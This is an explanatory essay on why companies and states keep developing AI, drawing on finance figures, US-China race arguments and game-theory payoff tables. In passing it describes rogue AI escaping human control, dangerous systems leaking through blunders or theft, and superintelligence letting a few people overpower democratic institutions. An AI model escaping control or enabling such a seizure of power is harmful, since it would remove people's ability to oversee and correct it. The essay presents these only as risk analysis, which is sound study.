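# Why companies and countries keep developing AI, and how carelessness could cause serious harm

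## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise need human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or carrying out a long task from a short instruction. Frontier developers are the handful of companies, and in some countries the state, that build the most capable AI models of their time. They expect large gains from this work in money, scientific discovery and military strength, but many researchers and politicians also expect serious dangers.

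People who discuss AI development often make two claims together. The persistence claim is that companies and states are unlikely to give up AI research, because they expect large benefits and fear that rivals would go on without them. The carelessness claim is that ordinary negligence could then cause serious damage, without anyone intending harm. Neither claim is a recommendation. The persistence claim is a forecast, and a lasting worldwide halt to AI research would refute it. The carelessness claim is only about what could happen, so a run of harmless years would weaken it but not disprove it.

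The two claims are connected because, if AI development continues, much of the risk depends on developers' precautions. A precaution is any test, safeguard, check or delay that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Precautions take time and money, and rivalry makes both scarce. A race is a contest in which developers gain from being ahead of each other, whether or not there is a finish line. In a race, a rival may pull ahead during a month of testing. Developers may then cut precautions because their rivals have done so or may do so, which is usually called a race to the bottom.

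Competition and carelessness don't always occur together, though. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, find that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators reject badly tested drugs and injured patients sue. Carelessness can also occur without strong competition. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded and killed its crew. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat the disaster as a case of "organizational negligence" without any urgent need to compete.

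### Early statements

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) stated the persistence claim bluntly. By the Singularity he meant the point at which intelligences greater than ours drive progress and our existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He expected it within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation, he reasoned, brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage too great to pass up, so laws or customs against such advances would only ensure "that someone else will get them first".

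This argument works well against unilateral restraint, where one developer or country stops or slows while its rivals remain free to continue. Vinge extended it to a world in which all governments are frightened at once, but he asserted that more than he argued for it. If every government forbade the work and could check on the others, it is not obvious who would be left to continue. He also qualified his claim in two ways. Progress in hardware might level off before machines reach human ability, in which case there would be no Singularity to prevent. And he thought people could still influence how the Singularity came about, much as a small push can start an avalanche.

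Vinge touched on carelessness less directly, while discussing whether designers could build rules of good behaviour into a superhuman machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. His argument assumes that making a machine safe makes it less able, but he gave no evidence for this. Where a precaution makes a product more reliable and customers can tell, competition might favour the safer product.

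Seven years later, Wired magazine (2000) published an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who saw much the same pressures but drew the opposite conclusion. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. He considered fleeing into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He feared an arms race over these technologies more than almost anything else, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. But he did not think it was too late, and he cited a precedent: the United States had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons.

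Joy's essay in Wired also contains many of the arguments against his own proposal, relinquishment. Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure. He wrote that cheating is harder to detect when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work, and these technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He thought the problem was difficult but could be solved if inspections took place on a scale nobody had attempted and companies gave up much of their commercial secrecy. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared within weeks, called his thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic".

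The essay also contains the carelessness claim. Joy discussed the fear that self-copying nanomachines might destroy the living world, and noted that "a simple laboratory accident" could cause this, without any terrorist or enemy state. He was writing about a speculative kind of nanotechnology, so his remark shows how old the worry is but isn't evidence about AI.

### Abandoning, pausing, pacing and withholding

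Vinge and Joy were arguing about whether anyone would give up a technology altogether. Developers have milder options. They can pause research for a fixed time or until some condition is met. They can pace it, slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Or they can withhold a single release, keeping one finished model from the public while their research continues as before.

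A pause can turn into abandonment if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) writes that postponing machines of general intelligence until someone could guarantee their safety would be a welcome achievement, but that history suggests we should not count on it. He also doubts that anyone will ever be able to give such a guarantee in advance. Such a pause has no visible end, so a rival deciding whether to join it would have to treat it as permanent. Bess also expects general intelligence to arrive through gradual, messy improvements, which would leave no obvious moment at which to stop.

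Hendrycks and colleagues describe ideal pacing as years of testing, monitoring and adjustment by society before work starts on the next generation of models, with the speed set by careful analysis rather than competition. They add that every developer would have to be confident that the others were being responsible too, or it would again feel the need to cut corners. Developers would give up less than under a complete stop, which may make agreement easier, but a slower pace is also harder to check from outside.

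Withholding a release requires the smallest sacrifice. The developer loses some sales for a while but keeps the model and everything it has learned. Keeping the model matters for the carelessness claim, because withholding protects the public only to the extent that the developer keeps the model secure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes cases in which a team knows it has built a dangerous system and doesn't intend to release it, but the system gets out because the team blunders or because hackers or soldiers take it.

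Evidence about one of these acts is therefore weak evidence about the others. If a company shelves a model for three months, we learn that it can bear that delay, but not whether it would close its laboratories. Even if Vinge is entirely right about bans, rivals might still be able to agree on a slower pace. Joy's precedent is poor evidence about pausing a commercial technology, because it involved abandoning a weapon that had no consumer market. Readers of the 2026 calls to slow AI down need to check which of the four acts each speaker wants.

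### Negligence, recklessness, malice and accident

The carelessness claim also needs precise terms, because very different conduct can cause the same damage. For example, a hypothetical firm sells hospitals an AI agent to maintain their computers. An agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. This one has a fault that, in certain conditions, makes it restart machines that are in use. One night it shuts down the monitors on a ward, and a patient dies.

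Suppose that an engineer had entered the fault in the firm's log before the release, with a note that nobody had tested how often it occurred, and that the manager who approved the release never opened the log. This is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take against a foreseeable harm. The manager did not know of the danger and ought to have known. (Courts have their own test of what care was reasonable.)

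Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead without good reason. The manager would be reckless if they read the note, understood that the fault could stop a ward's monitors, and approved the release anyway because a rival's product was coming out on Monday. Approving it with the same knowledge might have been defensible if the agent had been the only way to stop a computer virus already spreading through the hospitals.

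Malice is acting in order to cause harm. In a malicious version of the example, the manager approves the release in order to make the monitors fail, perhaps as part of a plan to extort money from the hospital. In a blameless accident, there is no engineer's note. The firm tests the agent as thoroughly as anyone in the trade knows how and finds nothing, because the fault appears only with a type of monitor that no manufacturer has built yet. The patient still dies, but no precaution that could fairly be expected of the firm would have prevented the death.

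Real cases are harder to classify. In the negligent version, the engineer knew about the fault, so the firm as a whole looks closer to reckless even though the manager was negligent. A company whose decision-makers seldom hear bad news will tend to appear careless where a better-informed one would appear reckless, which creates an uncomfortable incentive to keep decision-makers uninformed. The line between negligence and accident also moves over time, because after the first death of this kind, no other firm can say the harm was unforeseeable.

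Writers on AI risk draw these lines in different places. Grey and Segerie define an accident as harm from an unintentional failure when the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices, so by definition it is blameless. Yet they list "inadequate testing" among the causes, and a firm that tests inadequately has usually not followed reasonable practice. They use a separate category, indifference, for companies that know of a risk and accept it to protect revenue or market position, which is recklessness in the terms above. Their examples include Ford, which by their account calculated that lawsuits over the exploding fuel tank of its Pinto car would cost less than a recall. They have no separate category for negligence, where the firm did not know of the risk but should have, so cases of it end up among the accidents.

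Critch and Krueger come closer to it when they compare the accidental release of a dangerous AI system to a nuclear power plant meltdown, which someone is responsible for even though nobody caused it on purpose. They also expect such releases to become more likely in a race, because security is harder to put in place in a hurry.

People differ on whether the word "accident" rules out blame. Krueger later objected to the word in a post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, and one reader took him to mean that much of the danger lies somewhere between accident and misuse, in negligent events that nobody intends. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Both usages are common in ordinary English, which is a reason to write "blameless accident" when that is what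 one means.

### Where negligence falls among the AI risks

Two classifications of AI risk have been influential, and neither has a separate category for negligence. Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by source. Malicious use covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The AI race covers competitive pressure that drives companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in no one's interest. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control. Hendrycks and colleagues call the causes of these four risks intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively.

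Negligence fits most naturally among the organisational risks, where Challenger is the opening example, but careless conduct can also lead to harm that belongs under another heading. The paper describes a hypothetical company that saves money on information security because it is in a race. One of its systems leaks, and somebody with bad intentions uses it to do damage. A record of only that person's malice would miss the company's carelessness. The same applies to rogue AI. A firm that skips the tests which would have shown that it could not control its system has been negligent, whatever the system goes on to do.

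*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the older division of AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both views consider only the last step before the harm. They add a third perspective, structure, which considers the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use the technology. The three kinds of risk differ in what would have to change to reduce them. Reducing misuse means changing a wrongdoer's motives or access, and reducing accidents means changing the "patience, competence or caution of an engineer". A risk is structural when changing any one person's behaviour would leave it about the same.

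By that test, negligence is an accident risk, because it is a lack of caution. Their main example shows how quickly the classification can change. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The engineers knew what an emergency brake is for, so disabling it looks closer to recklessness than negligence, depending on what other safeguards they were counting on. The risk was also structural, because a different team under the same pressure might well have done the same. *Clarifications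 about structural risk from AI* states that some structural risks are also accident or misuse risks.

The remedy depends on which description fits best. If a more careful manager would have prevented the harm, training, better procedures or a new manager may be enough. But if a replacement would face the same rival and deadline, the incentives have to change for all the competitors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change those incentives through rules and liability, which is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. No such authority exists above rival countries.

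## What would a company or a country lose by stopping AI research?

A company or country that stops AI research gives up the benefits of that research, such as a new medicine. It also gives up the rewards of being first, which might be customers or a military lead. If its rivals continue, it may also be harmed by what they build. If it had no rivals, it would lose only the benefits of the research itself.

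### Benefits that need no rival

Even opponents of an AI race expect a lot from the technology. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would endanger everyone. Yet they think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

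Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly a machine designs it. A company or country would therefore lose less from a short pause in AI research, because these later steps, rather than research, delay some of the benefits.

A developer without rivals could also delay most of these benefits without losing them. If it spent an extra year on testing, it would get the same medicine a year later. People who fell ill in the meantime would go without it, and some of them might die, but everyone after them would gain as much as before. The developer would therefore have good reason both to continue and to be careful, since a disaster could deprive it of the benefits altogether. Stopping would lose all of them only if it were permanent, and even then people would keep the models that already exist.

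### What a company would lose

The two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, already have large revenues. Analysts usually quote their run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion in late November.

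A company that stopped research could keep earning this income for a while by selling its existing models, but it would lose customers as rivals released better ones. Its rivals are already close behind or level. Parekh gives the two companies' best models the same score. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, write that the leading labs change places on the leaderboards every month, and that users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience.

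Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what a company loses when its models fall slightly behind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks its models did poorly for a while compared with their competitors. Its revenue still grew by 45% over the three months, but its run rate had more than tripled in the first quarter. OpenAI's run rate went from just over $40 billion in August to Parekh's $70 billion in November. So a slightly weaker model seems to slow a company's growth within months, without shrinking its existing business. A company that stopped improving its models for a year would be in much worse trouble. If all its rivals stopped too, its customers would have no better model to switch to, and the company would avoid most of this loss.

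Companies would still have to pay for their long-term contracts even if everyone stopped AI research. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The amount due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its October rate, so the company would need to grow to pay it from revenue.

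Anthropic has more flexibility than these totals suggest, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights. The company would still need much of the computing power to serve customers with existing models, and it could try to sublet the rest, probably at a low price if the whole industry had stopped. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash on hand, enough to cover the next twelve months of these payments without any revenue. Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, but it could survive an indefinite one only if sales of its existing models kept growing or its suppliers agreed to new terms.

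The companies that build the data centres have committed even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of it, and some run for 30 years. Alphabet's share is above $1 trillion, nearly eight times the level of a year earlier. The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI research, such as Meta's consumer hardware. But it leaves out existing leases and debt, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected spending on AI infrastructure at about $745 billion for 2026 alone.

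A company that stopped AI research would still owe the money it had already committed to spend, so those commitments alone are no reason to continue. But stopping would take away the income that would have paid for them. Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in, though both have other very profitable products to fall back on. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative first, plans to have suppliers finance some of its projects and customers pay in advance, so an abrupt halt would hurt those suppliers and customers as well. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off. The spending totals don't show whether companies expect large profits or are afraid of being left out.

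Investors have bought shares because they expect growth. When Anthropic went public in November, its share price implied a value of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is more than eighteen times its run rate, and a halt to research would presumably destroy much of that value. Yet the new shareholders can't order the company to continue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The company must also weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to put in more money, and Anthropic, with $900.9 billion of obligations, may well need more.

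Its employees have a stake too. They could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so most of their holdings still depended on the share price. A company without research also has little to offer ambitious researchers, who could resign and do the same work for a competitor, taking much of the company's knowledge with them.

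Anthropic is an unusually clear case because it describes the danger itself. It warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz nonetheless reads the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its AI to improve AI (recursive self-improvement). In February 2026 the company had dropped an earlier commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

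Kaplan's defence is that if the company stopped alone, it would lose its position and do little for safety, because others would build the dangerous systems anyway. Both arguments depend on there being rivals. Without rivals, Anthropic would probably still do the research for the revenue and the scientific benefits, but it would lose its main excuse for doing it quickly.

### What a state would lose

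In its 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", the White House wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from Democrats and Republicans. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Vice President JD Vance said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control.

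If China vanished, the United States would still gain economic growth and medical advances from AI. It would have much less need for military AI, though still some, because it has other adversaries. Vance's fear would no longer apply. American leaders therefore seem more motivated by rivalry than companies are, at least in what they say. But their speeches also serve domestic political purposes. Technology lobbyists used the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have suited their members with or without China. The speeches are better evidence of which arguments work in Washington than of what the country would lose by pausing AI research.

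The government has also acted on the military motive. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US military, ordered AI into a range of its systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth was accepting a known danger for the sake of speed, and whether that is reckless depends on how good his reason is. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted the loss of a powerful customer on principle, but it did not slow its research.

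China's official goals for AI are partly domestic and partly competitive. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and public services. Those uses would keep nearly all their value even if the United States had no AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

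If they are right, American officials overestimate what the United States would lose by pausing, because they assume China shares their goal. But China could change its aims, and its research would bring it closer to superintelligence whether or not its leaders are in a hurry.

Most smaller states have no frontier developer, so they have no frontier research to stop. Their main concern is whether they can use other countries' models, and on what terms. They gain when knowledge spreads quickly and prices fall, and they are vulnerable if one foreign company or government can cut them off. In a worldwide halt, they would lose future benefits but might also avoid falling further behind. A few have more at stake because they supply the industry. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a halt to AI research would shrink the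 market for those machines.

### Is the United States really in a race with China?

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for the security publication Lawfare, think it is a mistake to see AI development as a race, because it has no end point as the space race did when someone reached the Moon. A country could win for good only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently, and they doubt that politicians who talk of winning mean that. A lead is also hard to keep because knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works the same way.

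Developers also learn from each other's products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so American businesses can download these models and run them on their own computers. If American developers stopped improving their models, some of their American customers could switch to Chinese ones.

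If a lead lasts only a few months, a developer loses little by giving it up. But a small gap also means that rivals would soon overtake a developer that paused, which makes the loss from pausing look large. Arbel and Tokson argue that the developer could catch up again. An American developer that resumed work after a pause could copy from whoever had gone ahead, much as DeepSeek had done. While the leader paused, its followers would also have less to copy and might slow down too. A permanent stop would still mean a substantial loss, and Arbel and Tokson don't propose one. They consider an American lead worth having, and want to weigh it against safety, as governments do with medicines or cars.

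Arbel and Tokson allow for some exceptions. Countries have kept an advantage for decades when it depends on factories and years of manufacturing experience, as with stealth aircraft. Recursive self-improvement could also make a lead last, if each generation of AI sped up the next. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns on research usually diminish and because AI needs hardware and electricity as well as ideas. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet that self-improvement will make a lead last. This may be the most important disagreement for judging what a country would lose by stopping. A country could recover from a year's pause if Arbel and Tokson are right, but it might not if Anthropic is right.

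*AI Race*, by Prasad and Welch, makes the case for competing. It appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk after the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest models. Prasad and Welch accept that the race has no finish line. They compare it to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which neither side could win permanently but each feared being weaker at any moment. They argue that if China developed economically transformative AI first, its economy might pull further and further ahead, and that the side with the bigger economy has tended to win large wars. Even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous, because Xi Jinping might see it as a limited chance to act against Taiwan.

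Their history supports only part of this. American factories outproduced the Axis in the Second World War, but they drew on an industrial base that had taken decades to build. The example is a reason to worry about a large and lasting gap, but it is weak evidence about a lag of a few months. Their argument about closing windows also applies to the other side. They mention that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their position to get worse. China might likewise decide to act before it was too late if it saw America pulling away, so speeding up also carries a risk of war.

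Prasad and Welch want the United States to stay ahead at all times, which would still permit a pause shorter than its lead. Judging by o1 and R1, that lead was about four months at the start of 2025. They also make an exception if fears about safety become overwhelming.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear weapons limit what the loser of such a contest could suffer. He thinks that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike or a perfect missile defence, because a defender can use decoys, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and an attacker could never test its plan in reality. A country far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This is less reassuring for Taiwan than for the United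 States and China, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons.

Leaders may not believe Fearon, and in the same volume Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could alone provoke a preventive attack. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing at what the other has. On her view, a pause would make that period longer, a drawback the other writers leave out. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. The case for moving quickly through the unclear period therefore depends on how well competitors maintain their precautions as they hurry.

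All these estimates assume that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that, and if they are right, the fear of a rival getting there first is a much weaker reason to race. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be about equally bad for Americans whether it came from California or China. Neither country could protect itself by stopping alone, but both would lose much less than they suppose if they stopped together.

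## Why might every developer keep going when all would prefer to slow down?

Two rivals may race even if both would prefer to slow down together. Each may be tempted to race because it would gain by doing so even if it knew the other would hold back. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Or each may race because it fears being left behind, though it would gladly hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. This second situation is called an assurance game.

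### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, builds both games from the same parts. Two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at an ordinary pace or to race, which means neglecting precautions for speed. One of them will get there first. Suppose that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, because the latecomer can still use the technology. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first, so each can expect 6. A country that holds back while its rival races has only a one-in-four chance of being first. If either country races, the added danger of a disaster reduces what each can expect by 1.

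A country that races alone can then expect 7 (three-quarters of 10, plus a quarter of 2, minus 1), and the other country can expect 3. If both race, each can expect 5. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Cost of danger: 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by racing whether Country 2 holds back (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). Country 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get 5, when both could have had 6 by holding back. A mutual promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

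Now raise the cost of the danger from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Cost of danger: 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If it trusts its rival to hold back, holding back gives it 6 rather than 5, and if it expects its rival to race, racing gives it 3 rather than 1. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

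In general, let A be the value of arriving first, B the value of arriving second, x the chance that a restrained country beats a racing one, and c the loss from the danger. Ignoring the danger, a country expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing when its rival is restrained. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. In the example, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which lies between the two values of c.

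Calling the race inevitable is therefore a claim about how the prize compares with the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma, the race continues until somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races. In the assurance game, it continues only while the countries distrust each other, and they may not need much trust to stop. If the danger is set at 3, a country should hold back when it sees more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will, and if the danger is set at 10, it should do so when it sees more than a one-fifth chance.

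If leads last only a few months, as Arbel and Tokson believe, then A is not much larger than B, and even a moderate danger makes the situation an assurance game. Vinge expected governments to continue even in deadly fear of the result. In an assurance game they might, but only because they also feared each other.

### Is racing against a state's own interest?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that well-informed states would be in an assurance game. They reason from what advocates of racing believe, accepting for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

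A race makes war more likely, because a state that is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack its rival's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game, run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The leading state would be safe from attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader could try to hide its project, but that much construction and electricity use is hard to hide. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety. Spies could erase the lead by stealing the work, and a rival that can't steal it would be more tempted to attack.

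A state that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But very fast growth leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If the system did stay under control, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as they could defeat a foreign army, so an American project might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

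In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if far from perfect.

Fear of disaster is not enough to make a country stop. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, since that is the smaller risk. But if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back, even though its values and its view of the technology had not changed.

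Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to look different from civilian AI. Inspectors could easily count data centres, but would find it harder to tell what each is for. Today's frontier developers sell the results of their most advanced research to ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish civilian work from superintelligence work within a single company. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspections would also be harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

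Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, come to a similar conclusion by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time. At first each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because of dangers such as war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical success in aligning AI would deal with only some of these. Racing also undermines safety research, because much of that research consists of tests for when a model is too dangerous to develop further, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

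The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. Finally, they turn the game into an assurance game by raising the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating countries could set common safety rules and check on each other.

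Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of these numbers matters. Even so, their last step assumes much of what sceptics dispute, because it gives joint restraint the benefits of successful cooperation. A simpler change would have avoided that assumption. They subtract the danger only when both countries race, although one reckless country could cause a disaster alone. If they had also subtracted it from the lone racer's payoff, as the RAND model does, that payoff would have fallen further, from 3 to 2. Racing alone would then have been worse than joint restraint, which was worth 3 before the last step.

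They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. Writing in 2025, they did not believe a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

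### The best reply

Defenders of racing can accept that a disaster would be terrible but deny that governments think one is likely. These games depend on what the players believe. Abraham and colleagues conclude that if Washington and Beijing both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, however dangerous the technology really is. Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment implies that he weighs the payoffs this way.

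Katzke and Futerman could answer that anyone who believes in the prize must also believe in the danger, because the same power produces both. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish whether the prize or the danger grows faster. In the RAND example, doubling the gap between first and second place from 8 to 16 raises the gain from racing from 2 to 4, so a danger that would cause a loss of 3 no longer deters anyone. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as unrelated, and list this among the limitations of their model.

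The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the harm at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The more confident government will race whatever its rival does. If the more worried government knows this, it will race too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. One confident government is enough to start a race, so persuading only one side of the danger achieves little. This is probably the strongest objection to the optimists.

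A country can also try to stop its rival by force. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of sabotage could slow AI down for a time. They are unsure whether the threat is worth the risk, because a strike on a data centre might lead to nuclear war.

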